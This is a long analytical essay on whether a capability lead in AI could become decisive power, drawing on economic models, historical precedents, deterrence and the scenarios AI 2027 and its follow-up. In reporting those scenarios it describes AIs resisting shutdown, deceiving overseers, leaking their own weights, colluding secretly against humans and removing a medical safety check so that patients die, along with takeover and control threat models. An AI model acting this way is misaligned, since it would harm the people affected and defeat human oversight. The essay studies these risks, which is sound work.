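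A rival that stole the leader's model but had only a fifth of its chips could run a fifth as many copies. If λ is 0.75, those copies would make discoveries at about 30 percent of the leader's pace, so the rival would start to fall behind again right after the theft.

Governments can deliberately worsen the shortage. Companies can use advanced chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad, but a US rule of November 2026 restricts this for Chinese companies.

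Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that was 93 days behind at the start of December, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. The rule was too new to have had much effect on that model, so the lag could grow over the next year even if Moonshot's researchers learn everything their American counterparts know. The lag could also stay short, since a chip shortage gives researchers a strong reason to use chips more efficiently.

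Under the rule, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all still buy or rent advanced chips, and they have the least catching up to do. Tighter limits on Chinese computing power could therefore leave a small group of US companies further ahead of everyone else without giving any one of them a longer lead over the other two.

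## When a capability lead becomes decisive power

The last premise in the argument for a lone winner is that a company far ahead of every other could turn its lead into power before anyone could stop it. The simplest objection is that even the largest AI company is tiny next to the world economy, so it would have to become enormously more productive to outweigh everyone else.

### How much more productive the leader would have to be

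Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the estimate in Grace's guide that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. In the discussion below the guide, he added that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

The leading companies are now much bigger than that. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, which comes to $68 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a later annual rate of about $81 billion. For world output, we can use the round figure of $100 trillion a year from Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*.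 Dividing the output a company would need by its current revenue gives the required rise in productivity:

| Starting size | To reach a tenth of world output | To match all of world output |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (Christiano's example) | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |
| $68 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 147-fold | 1,471-fold |
| $81 billion (end of October 2026) | 123-fold | 1,235-fold |

So the requirement that Christiano put at 10,000-fold is now closer to 120-fold, simply because the companies have grown.

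The new figures are probably too low, because revenue overstates what a company produces itself. Much of Anthropic's revenue pays for chips, electricity and data centres that other companies supply, and the company made an operating loss in the third quarter. A company that sold a thousand times as much AI work would also have to charge less for each piece. Everyone else would be improving too. In the example of two projects three months apart, the leader's software became 512 times as good as when it started, but only 14 times as good as its follower's.

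Revenue can also understate a company's strength. One commenter under Grace's guide compared a superintelligence to a large island whose internal trade is invisible from outside. If a company's AI spends most of its time improving the company's own systems, that work doesn't appear as revenue because no customer pays for it.

The same commenter questioned whether a project needs to outproduce the world, since controlling a small but vital part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. A project could also take resources instead of earning them. If it captured wealth faster than the world created it, the project would eventually own most of the world's wealth. World output grows by about 3 percent a year, or $3 trillion, so the project would have to take about that much every year, which is about 37 times Anthropic's current revenue.

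Christiano replied that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everyone else. He thought AI looked more suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. An economically dominant company would have factories, offices and computers that a state could take by force. He considered such a seizure much more likely than a productive company starting to steal the world's resources without facing serious consequences.

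Christiano conceded that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict against a completely unprepared world, though he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. He also conceded that the value of different resources could change abruptly. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the economy, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then hold 90 percent. He thought this unlikely, and less of a danger if the change was slow enough for others to see it coming.

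### How long a lead would have to be

Kokotajlo considers time instead of size. He starts from Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and asks how long a lead would have had to be to prove decisive in the original.

He puts the lead at about 30 years. He compares countries using Elo, the chess rating system in which a player with 400 more points wins about 90 percent of the time. Several times in the past 300 years, he claims, the strongest country was at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. If the Germany of 1939 had appeared in 1910 with all its tanks and aircraft, it would probably have beaten everyone else combined. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks one ship of a new type could often have defeated every ship of the old type.

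Thirty years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution corresponds to three years at 10 times that pace, and to 0.3 years, or under four months, at 100 times. We can also turn the calculation around and ask how fast progress must be for a given lead to be worth 30 years:

| Lead | Pace needed, compared with the Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 120 times |
| 6 months | 60 times |
| 1 year | 30 times |
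| 3 years | 10 times |

Most current leads are between three and seven months, so for one to become decisive, the world would have to change at least 50 times as fast as it did during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo favors the leader more in his own scenario, where he equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times that period's pace, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years.

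The weak point in this argument is that Kokotajlo's conversion works only if AI speeds up the whole economy, including construction, by about as much as it speeds up research. The Germany of 1939 had 30 years of better designs, but it also had the factories, fuel and trained soldiers to use them. If research became 100 times faster while shipyards worked at today's pace, a three-month lead would provide 25 years of progress in ship design but only three months of shipbuilding.

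No country has had a 30-year lead over all the others in the past three centuries. Kokotajlo notes that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He argues that it is much harder to stop leaks from a whole economy than from one AI project. He also says the great powers held one another back, and thinks that in 1910 any one of them could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted.

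### Atomic bombs and the Spanish conquests

The United States had a four-year lead in atomic weapons. A participant in the discussion under Grace's guide argued that it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and building more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the bombers would have had to get past a strong air force and air defences, and that losing a few cities might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. Grace added that even if the plan could have worked for the United States, which was already a large part of the world, it would have been hard for any small group.

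American leaders were also unwilling to try. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, President Eisenhower rejected such a war because it would kill so many people: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The United States had earlier proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union refused because it would have been outvoted.

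An AI might not share Eisenhower's reluctance. One commenter, drawing on a point of Bostrom's, imagined a plan equally likely to bring world domination or destruction. The American government would probably have turned it down, but an AI that cared only about how much it could gain might accept. The atomic case therefore gives limited reassurance about an AI acting for itself, though it is more reassuring about AI that a cautious government controls.

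The Spanish conquests in the Americas look like a better precedent for a small group defeating a large one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. The participant who raised these cases argued that this was no fluke, since it happened twice.

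But neither Cortés nor Pizarro won with a few hundred soldiers alone. Many thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs, fought beside Cortés, and he took over a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed much of its population. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were ending a civil war. Steel, horses and guns helped, but they might not have been enough against a healthy and united opponent.

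Years later, Kokotajlo replied in the same discussion that an AI could have local allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one side and somehow ending up in charge. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join Cortés, because the Aztecs were the threat they knew. A government losing a war might similarly accept help from a powerful AI, even if it would be safer for every government to refuse.

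Neither conqueror kept his power. The Spanish crown soon took it away from Cortés, and rival Spaniards killed Pizarro in 1541. The Incas held out in their last stronghold until 1572. Spain never dominated its European neighbours in this way, because they had similar weapons and had already lived through the same diseases. The conquerors' advantage was overwhelming only against people who had never met anything like them. People today, by contrast, have been discussing the possibility of an AI takeover for decades.

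### When an economic lead reinforces itself

A leader might also become dominant without defeating anyone, by growing until nobody could catch up. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, calls this a decisive economic advantage. It exists when an early lead reinforces itself so strongly that no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time, barring a large outside shock.

His model has two competing economies, and it tracks three gaps between them:

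- the technology gap, or how much better the leader's AI is
- the deployment gap, or how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy
- the hardware gap, or how many more chips, data centres and power supplies it has for running AI

Each gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests, but the gaps also widen one another. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

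Suppose that hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Let a and b be the yearly rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would close if neither affected the other. Let c be how strongly wider use improves the leader's technology, and d how strongly better technology widens its use. The two economies converge if

ab > cd

If a and b are both 0.2 and c and d are both 0.1, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.01, so the gaps close, eventually halving about every seven years. The model measures gaps as logarithms, so halving a fourfold lead leaves a twofold lead. If c and d are 0.9 instead, the right side is 0.81 and the gaps widen, even though each would have closed quickly without the other's effect.

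An intelligence explosion corresponds to a negative a, meaning that the leader's better AI directly helps it make further improvements faster than the follower can copy them. The gaps then always widen, however quickly the deployment gap would otherwise close.

A shortage of hardware can slow the leader down, but it can also protect the lead. Let k be the rate at which the hardware gap would close by itself, and m how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. When hardware limits how much AI each side can use, and investment responds quickly, convergence requires

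a(k − m) > cm

With a and k at 0.2 and c at 0.5, the gap widens once m rises above about 0.057. On Sytsma's scale, this roughly means mobilising another 6 percent of national income a year for AI hardware. That would be a huge effort, but it would not require self-improving AI. Slow investment delays the widening but cannot prevent it when hardware is plentiful.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each simulation covered 20 years. Adding up all the combinations gives these totals:

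| Outcome | Simulations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The gap tends to close | 844 | 21% |
| The gap tends to widen, but is less than 100-fold by year 20 | 1,132 | 28% |
| The leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's | 2,024 | 51% |

In the simulations, a longer head start hardly changed how often the gap closed, but when the gap widened, it grew larger. With quick investment, the gap reached 100-fold in 46 percent of simulations with a three-month head start and 62 percent of those with a two-year head start.

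The 51 percent depends on the assumptions Sytsma chose, so it should not be read as a probability. Sytsma varied the technology gap's effect on its own growth evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, which made a lead in technology speed up its own growth in about five-eighths of the simulations. These simulations produced 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme results. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only 82, or about 5 percent, reached a 100-fold gap. The model therefore suggests that extreme dominance is possible without an intelligence explosion but much less common. Many of the gaps in the middle row were small, with the leader's income averaging only about 30 percent above the follower's after 20 years.

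Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy restricted the leader's chips and supply chains. At medium strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 6 percent of the cases with self-reinforcing technology and 67.5 percent of the others. At high strength, those figures rose to 11.5 and 92.8 percent. Acting earlier helped most in the self-reinforcing cases, where a strong policy worked about a quarter of the time if it began soon enough.

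The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it. It leaves out trade in goods and services, new alliances and most government reactions. It also does not establish the fourth premise, because Sytsma does not claim that a country with 100 times its rival's income could force the rival to obey.

### A company that governments depend on

Cotra argued in June 2026 that a company could gain power over states without an economy of that size. She wrote that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use it to find and repair flaws that other AI systems could exploit. Auditors may need it to detect fraud at high speed, and armies to defend against other armies' AI.

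This dependence would be less dangerous if governments could choose among several equally good suppliers. But Cotra thinks that if one company is a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers, there is a good chance it will soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Police and armed forces might then have to rely on that company's AI to defend them against the same AI.

Cotra describes two ways the company could use this position. It could sell its AI to the government after training it to be loyal to the company or its chief executive. The state would then be much as if foreign double agents ran it. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and have it develop weapons that threatened even the American military. The first route avoids most of the productivity objection, because the company would use the state's weapons and officials instead of having to match them.

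Having several companies at the same level would help, but Cotra thinks this is hard to arrange and that a closer race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe. She also worries that the AI systems running rival armies might cooperate against the people on both sides, even if the systems had different goals. Humans could then end up without power even in a world with many powerful AIs.

She is interested instead in two requirements for companies. They would have to sell access to any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train the models to have a different loyalty. Outside inspectors would have to check compliance with both requirements.

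The first remedy would let governments and competitors see what the leading AI can do and use it for their own defence. But the company would still own the model and run the computers, and unless the law also covered price and quantity, it could keep most of the capacity for itself. If the model could help people make weapons, selling it to everyone would create a new danger. The second remedy deals more directly with misuse by the company, but inspectors would have to detect a loyalty that someone had hidden in a system more capable than any they could use to examine it. A government that could rewrite the law could also use a law-abiding AI for its own purposes.

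### Coalitions and nuclear deterrence

Countries have often joined forces against one that threatened to dominate them. Kokotajlo rates the Axis powers of 1941 at about 300 Elo points below the rest of the world combined, which would give them roughly a 15 percent chance of winning. Christiano expects weaker projects to share their technology for the same reason, until at most a handful of competing groups remain.

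Kokotajlo doubts that rivals could pool their research so easily. The leader can also try to prevent a coalition by offering each potential member a separate deal. A country that accepts gets better medicine, a stronger economy and protection from its neighbours. A country that refuses gives up those benefits immediately to avoid a distant and uncertain danger. The Tlaxcalans faced a similar choice. A slow takeoff gives countries more time to notice the danger, but also more years of benefits to lose by refusing.

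A country that falls behind in AI can still deter attacks with nuclear weapons. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* explains that deterrence works if the country's leaders are able and willing to retaliate, enough of its weapons survive an attack, and the retaliation would hurt the attacker in a way it cares about. To be decisive against a nuclear power, an AI lead would have to remove at least one of these conditions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that military capability would also have to improve extremely fast, because otherwise other states could keep up or intervene.

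Even very reliable weapons may not be enough for decisive power. Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of stopping each of 300 warheads, and failures are independent. On average three would get through, and the attacker would have only about a 5 percent chance of stopping them all. It would also have to trust a system it had never been able to test in a real war.

The best reply is that a leader might never give anyone a reason to retaliate. Nuclear weapons deter invasions and massive attacks, but no government would launch them in response to a company winning too many contracts. They are even less useful against a company in the country that owns them, and they do not help if the officials who control them depend on that company's AI for information. An AI acting for itself might also care little about the cities that retaliation would destroy, though it would still need power stations,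 chip factories and people to run them.

### Sabotage and seizure

Rivals could act before the leader gains a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate AI alone, and this threat should discourage such attempts. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. They think the right safeguards could turn the impulse to intervene into stable deterrence.

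The idea is somewhat persuasive because the more convincing the case that the first superintelligence will be decisive, the more reason rivals have to stop it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state can race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries don't understand the stakes, can't see the project, or believe they can win. Adversaries would believe they can win only if the race were close, in which case the leader couldn't be sure of winning either.

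This kind of deterrence works, however, only if states know how far their rivals have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often will not. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. A government could similarly miss a breakthrough, or mistake a large commercial data centre for a military project and attack it. If each side fears a sudden breakthrough by the other, both may feel pressure to attack first.

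Speed makes the problem worse. In the example of two projects three months apart, most of the gap opened in the last five months. A rival that waited for clear evidence would have only those months to find it, agree on what it meant and act. But spying might also shorten the lead because, as AI Frontiers notes, the access that lets a state monitor a project can also let it steal the project's secrets.

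A government has the easier option of taking control of a company on its own territory. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought that states could easily monitor very large projects but would find it hard to trace small ones designed to be secret. The leading companies now run very large projects. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. That is about 11 years of revenue at the October rate. A company that needs so much from landlords, chip suppliers and power companies cannot hide, and a government could cut it off from them without entering its offices.

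If a government seizes a company's AI, the company is less likely to rule the world, but whoever controls the government gets the same AI. One reader of Cotra's essay thought full or partial nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The reader expected the executive branch to gain a lot of control over what the most advanced models are trained to pursue, and called this concerning. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that if a state wins the race, an AI powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the people in charge of it unprecedented power at home, which courts and parliaments might be unable to limit.

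A government could also act too late. It is most able to seize the company early on, but officials may not recognise the danger while the company still looks like an ordinary supplier. By the time they do, the government may depend on the company's AI for its defences and for any operation to take over the company.

### Factories, experiments and weapons

Building things takes time, which gives others a chance to respond. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. A new weapon also needs materials, energy and physical tests. It then has to work with an army's existing equipment, and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* warns that it may fail when soldiers first use it outside the laboratory.

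Suppose a leader designs a decisive weapon six months before its rival, and each needs two and a half years to build a factory for it. The leader will still get the weapon six months before the rival. But during construction, the rival may see the factory, and other countries may attack it. The slow parts of the work can also shrink the advantage from better thinking, as Amdahl's law shows for research.

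Better AI could shorten these delays by improving designs before anyone builds them, running construction sites more efficiently or converting existing factories. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* also predicts that the first decisive technology will be one people already foresee, because a leader would have good reason to take the first opportunity rather than wait for a better one. For example, H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one. If the basic idea is already known, the leader may need fewer experiments, but its rivals will also know what to look for.

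A leader could avoid most of the delay by relying on software, money and advice, which pass through existing computers, banks and governments and require no new factory. If it did need a factory, it could build one openly as a commercial project, much as AI companies now build data centres. Cotra's company might spend the two or three years of construction as a trusted supplier to the governments it would later overpower.

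## Takeoff speeds and numbers of minds compared

A company that needs three years to build a decisive weapon will win only if its rivals still cannot match or stop it when the weapon is ready. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how soon the leader's ideas reach its rivals, and how long the leader needs to turn ability into power. It also depends on how many projects are close to the leader, since the leader has to stay ahead of or defeat all of them.

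A faster takeoff also makes the same head start a larger advantage. If AI becomes about 1,000 times as capable over five years of steady growth, a leader four months ahead stays about 1.6 times as capable as its rival. If the same growth takes five months, a leader with the same lead is 256 times as capable.

The table combines takeoff speed with the number of projects near the frontier when AI begins to do most AI research. The assumptions in the middle columns would make each outcome plausible, but they are not forecasts.

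| Takeoff and capable projects | r | Delay before ideas spread | Time to turn capability into power | Likely distribution of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, one | Well above 1 | Longer than the takeoff | Shorter than the rivals' delay | One project, or its AI, holds decisive power |
| Fast, few | Well above 1 | Weeks to a few months | About as long as the lead | One winner, or a few armed rivals that make a deal |
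| Fast, many | Well above 1 | Days | Longer than the delay | Many at first, then whoever has the most chips |
| Slow, one | About 1 or below | Years | Years | A dominant company that its government can restrain, at least early on |
| Slow, few | About 1 or below | Months | Years | A few companies and their governments |
| Slow, many | Below 1 | Weeks to months | Years | Widely spread, with more for owners of chips and capital |

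A fast takeoff with many capable projects would be hard to sustain because, although ideas can spread within days, chips cannot. A slow takeoff with only one capable project would need much better secrecy than companies have managed so far, since rivals have recently matched most advances within three to seven months. A takeoff could also fall between fast and slow. On the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months.

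### One human-level system among humans

Suppose one company has the only human-level AI, which it can copy but hardly improve, because r is below 1. With all of OpenAI's computing power, the company could run about 20 million copies, roughly the number of workers in Canada. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, who produce $100 trillion a year, or about $28,000 each. The copies would add about 0.6 percent to world output if each produced that much, and 4 percent if each produced $200,000.

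The company would then matter about as much as a rich country. People could still understand its AI's work, and other companies would have time to build their own. The AI could do great harm, especially if millions of copies acted together against their owner's wishes, but it would be much less powerful than everyone else combined.

A huge AI workforce may speed up research less than its size suggests. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month scenario, describes an American company called OpenBrain that runs 200,000 copies of an excellent AI programmer. They do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed. Progress in algorithms becomes only four times as fast, because programming is just one part of research and the AI is still poor at deciding which experiments to run.

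### One superintelligence after a fast takeoff

OpenBrain's AI soon learns to make those decisions too, and the scenario turns into a fast takeoff. The pace of algorithmic progress, compared with what people could achieve without AI, rises from three times in January 2027 to 50 times in September. Multiplying these figures by two months shows roughly what a two-month lead would be worth:

| Month in the scenario | Pace of progress | Ordinary progress in a two-month lead |
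|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 3 times | 6 months |
| March 2027 | 4 times | 8 months |
| June 2027 | 10 times | 20 months |
| August 2027 | 25 times | About 4 years |
| September 2027 | 50 times | About 8 years |

China's leading company, DeepCent, is two months behind OpenBrain in August. Its spies stole an OpenBrain model in February, but it has only half of OpenBrain's computing power and then loses its last spy. By December, OpenBrain has a superintelligence.

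The scenario depends on r staying high and on rivals being unable to keep up through theft. It also assumes that people willingly hand over power. Officials use the AI in government and the armed forces because it is useful and they fear China. If they refused, OpenBrain would have the same research lead, but gaining control would be much harder.

Yet even after a fast takeoff, the superintelligence in *AI 2027*'s darker ending does not win quickly or alone. It could perhaps launch a coup in December 2027, but it waits because people could still switch it off. It spends the next two and a half years gaining trust and building robots. By then, DeepCent's AI is also superhuman. Rather than fight, the two AIs secretly agree to replace themselves with a jointly designed successor, which kills nearly everyone in 2030.

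The early part of the scenario has been fairly accurate about speed. In it, AI roughly doubles the pace of algorithmic progress before January 2027, and METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before. These are different measures, however, and the scenario's fastest progress is still to come. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, those events would take five years, and the takeoff would be slow.

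### A leading project in a slow takeoff

In a slow takeoff, a leader a few months ahead of its rivals would have somewhat better products and probably more money. The leader could gain a decisive advantage only by staying ahead for years, making governments depend on it, or reaching a point where progress suddenly speeds up.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote Bostrom's example of the last possibility, in which one project is six months ahead of the next. Each project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, the point where the AI itself drives most further improvement, and then three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes after 12 months, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. For the first nine months, an observer might have seen two similar projects making steady progress.

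Governments could try to keep the takeoff slow. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later proposal from the group behind *AI 2027*, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that neither is cheating. Rodriguez and Cox explain that superintelligence would then arrive in 2040, after a decade of work on safety and on spreading power widely. The economy would still roughly double every year. If AI capability grew at the same rate, a company four months ahead of a rival would be only about 26 percent more capable.

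The plan would also make ideas spread sooner. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for companies in several countries to advance slowly, and Kokotajlo wants them to be open about everything except their models' weights. A leader could then keep its trained model and chips to itself, but not its methods.

### A few near-equal projects

*AI 2027* gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its competitors. By early 2026, the gaps between several American companies were much smaller, so a follow-up written with the same group, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, gives OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind. A month is still a large lead once research runs at 25 times its ordinary pace, because it then equals about two years of ordinary progress.

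Because the race is close, companies release AI before they understand it. One AI removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software to make it faster, and four patients die. But the race also produces more varied AIs. A company called Elaris is slower to adopt a form of reasoning that people cannot read, and its AI, Elara-3, ends up with goals that suit its developers. The government then has Elara-3 and OpenBrain's treacherous Agent-4 examine each other. Agent-4 is clever enough to make the results ambiguous, but they are still worrying enough that the president shuts Agent-4 down.

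Humanity does much better in the follow-up than in the darker ending of *AI 2027*. It keeps the Earth and a quarter of the resources in space, while two hostile AIs get the rest. The stories differ in the number of companies, but the follow-up also assumes that Agent-4 resists being shut down, that AI is slightly easier to make safe, and that the American government responds somewhat more competently. We therefore can't tell how much of the better ending comes from competition.

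### The polarity problem

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a simple model of a race between two AIs to examine how likely it is that only one is left with power. Both AIs seek power and can plan strategically. The first to finish its takeoff attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The attack permanently disables the second AI unless its defence is finished, in which case the attack fails. Both AIs know which is ahead, they face each other only once, and they do not bargain.

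The first AI wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's. If the lag is 60 days, an attack takes six days and a defence takes three, the leader can complete its attack long before its rival is ready. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence still takes three, the rival is ready after 18 days and survives. In one example, someone confident that the lag will last months and that attacks and defences will take only days should put the chance of a single winner at 92 percent or more. The best closed and open models are now about three months apart. If the first two such AIs had the same lag, any attack that took less than three months would succeed, however quick the defence.

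The condition does not include the length of the takeoff, because it is the same for both AIs. Bostrom's example suggests that the shape of the takeoff matters a great deal, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that their model differs from his because it ignores how capable the attacker is compared with the defender. A faster takeoff could still matter within the model if it produced a more advanced AI that needed less time to attack. If attack and defence both became ten times faster and the lag stayed the same, the leader would usually benefit.

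The reverse also holds, so limiting AIs' resources can protect the follower. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the follower starts 51 days after the leader. The defence is ready on day 101, one day too late. If a chip shortage makes both the attack and the defence take 50% longer but the lag stays the same, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready on day 126.

Attack may be easier than defence, at least in cybersecurity. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding one the defender has missed. If the defender finds and repairs 90, that chance falls to 10 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest that developers use AI to find and repair flaws before any attack.

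The AIs can then choose whether to attack. An AI that would lose little by failing should attack even when its chances are poor, while one that would face severe retaliation might refrain. An AI that isn't sure it is ahead has more reason to defend itself. Additional rivals also make total victory harder. If a leader has a 90 percent chance of defeating each rival, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 59 percent chance of defeating five rivals and a 35 percent chance of defeating ten. But similar AIs might share flaws, so one method of attack could work against all of them.

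The assumption that AIs will not bargain is the most doubtful. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that each side would have reason to lie about its strength, and that the leader could break any promise once it had grown stronger. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that similar problems are especially likely between AIs and people. But in both fictional scenarios, AIs solve these problems by jointly building a new AI to enforce their agreement. Each side would have to verify the new AI's goals, which no developer can yet do reliably. If they managed it, the enforcer might become a singleton, so bargaining would not necessarily leave several powers.

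The model is also about conflict between AIs. The paper suggests that a struggle between AI and humanity would look more like a conventional war, so even if one AI is likely to disable the others, it is not equally likely to rule the world.

### Wide diffusion

If research keeps getting harder and ideas keep spreading, many companies and countries could have AI close to the best. In a scenario from CFG, a European think tank, money for giant data centres becomes harder to raise as European governments invest more. The top company in one European country almost matches the American and Chinese leaders within a year, and major incidents remain rare. The scenario depends on slower spending by the leaders, which gives followers a chance to catch up before AI can do most of the research.

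Groups would still have unequal influence, because one with 1,000 times as many chips could run far more copies of the same model. But no group could easily deny AI to the rest. The main risk would come from what the weakest or most reckless groups did with AI. Chan and colleagues point out that viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. In areas like this, a few malicious users could do more damage than thousands of careful users could prevent.

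Copies of an AI running in many places can still act as a single power. In the follow-up to *AI 2027*, Agent-4 leaks its own weights onto the internet, and more than a dozen countries start using it to reduce their dependence on the United States. Each country believes it has gained an AI of its own, but the copies share Agent-4's goals and work together against their hosts.

### The case for a social explosion

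In a March 2026 article in *Science*, Evans and colleagues say they think the picture of one mind racing ahead is probably wrong. They argue that earlier intelligence explosions came from new kinds of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew larger. Language let people build on existing knowledge without each having to rediscover it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of that intelligence into institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run.

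On this view, AI continues the same process. Language models learn from the record of human communication, and Evans and colleagues cite the experiments on internal debate as evidence that reasoning remains social even inside one model. People will work with agents in changing groups, some with one person directing many agents and others with one AI serving many people. Eight billion people might eventually interact with trillions of agents, and intelligence would grow as a city does, by adding people and connections between them.

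If there are many advanced AIs rather than one, making each of them safe separately will not be enough. Companies now train models largely through human feedback, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They want institutions for agents as well, with defined roles like those of judge, lawyer and jury in a courtroom. A labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might check an AI that the government uses. Evans and colleagues worry that a fixation on a single godlike machine will lead to policies against something that may never exist.

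The historical argument is good evidence that organisation can greatly increase intelligence, but weaker evidence that individual minds matter little. Primates that live in larger groups also tend to have larger brains, and the human brain roughly tripled in size before the first cities. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the Go skill humans had developed over centuries by playing against itself. The next intelligence explosion could involve better minds and better ways of organising them.

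### Many minds under one owner

Even if Evans and colleagues are right about how AI will think, power could still be concentrated, because one owner could control the entire society of agents. They note that a corporation or state, made up of many people, can already act as one agent that no member fully controls.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's 250,000 AI copies form something like a corporation by June 2027, with divisions and managers. The copies share work and check one another, but in the story's more hopeful ending, a ten-member committee of company leaders and officials decides what happens to them. It votes six to four to slow them down, and OpenBrain then cuts off their shared memory and later shuts them down entirely.

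Whether power is divided among several holders depends on who owns the computers, who sets the agents' goals, and whether any agent can refuse an order or take its work elsewhere. If one company can retrain or delete a million agents, they are one power, even if they disagree with each other. A thousand agents belonging to 20 companies, each with its own chips and legal rights, might be 20 powers, even if they all ran the same model. There would be fewer powers if that model had goals of its own and the copies cooperated.

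Evans and colleagues' recommendations support this distinction. They say that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself and that power must check power. These checks would be unnecessary if a society of minds automatically divided power among its members. Evans and colleagues give a reason to think it less likely that one indivisible mind will do everything, but they don't rule out one company or government directing all the minds.

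### How one becomes many, and many become one

The number of powers can also change during a takeoff, even if growth rates differ only slightly. If one project doubles its capability every five months and a rival that starts out equal doubles every six, the first is four times as capable after five years. Companies can merge, as two of the three American companies do in the follow-up to *AI 2027* because neither can catch OpenBrain alone. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the president has the five trailing American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent.

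One project can become several when someone steals or copies its model. Copies within a single project can also become divided. After OpenBrain cuts off its agents' shared memory, researchers question isolated copies about their past work. The copies cannot coordinate their stories, and their contradictory lies help reveal what they were hiding.

These changes affect the number of projects and the number of goals in different ways:

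| Event | Number of projects | Number of separate goals among the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies merge and keep one model | Falls | Falls |
| Spies steal a model and run it unchanged | Rises or stays the same | Stays the same or falls |
| Rival AIs secretly agree to cooperate | Stays the same | Falls in practice |
| A developer isolates an AI's instances | Stays the same | May rise |

Secret cooperation would be the hardest to notice, because anyone counting companies would see healthy competition. In the follow-up, DeepCent's AI and a stolen copy of Agent-4 effectively merge while Chinese and American officials still consider each other the main threat.

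### The dangers of one winner and of competition

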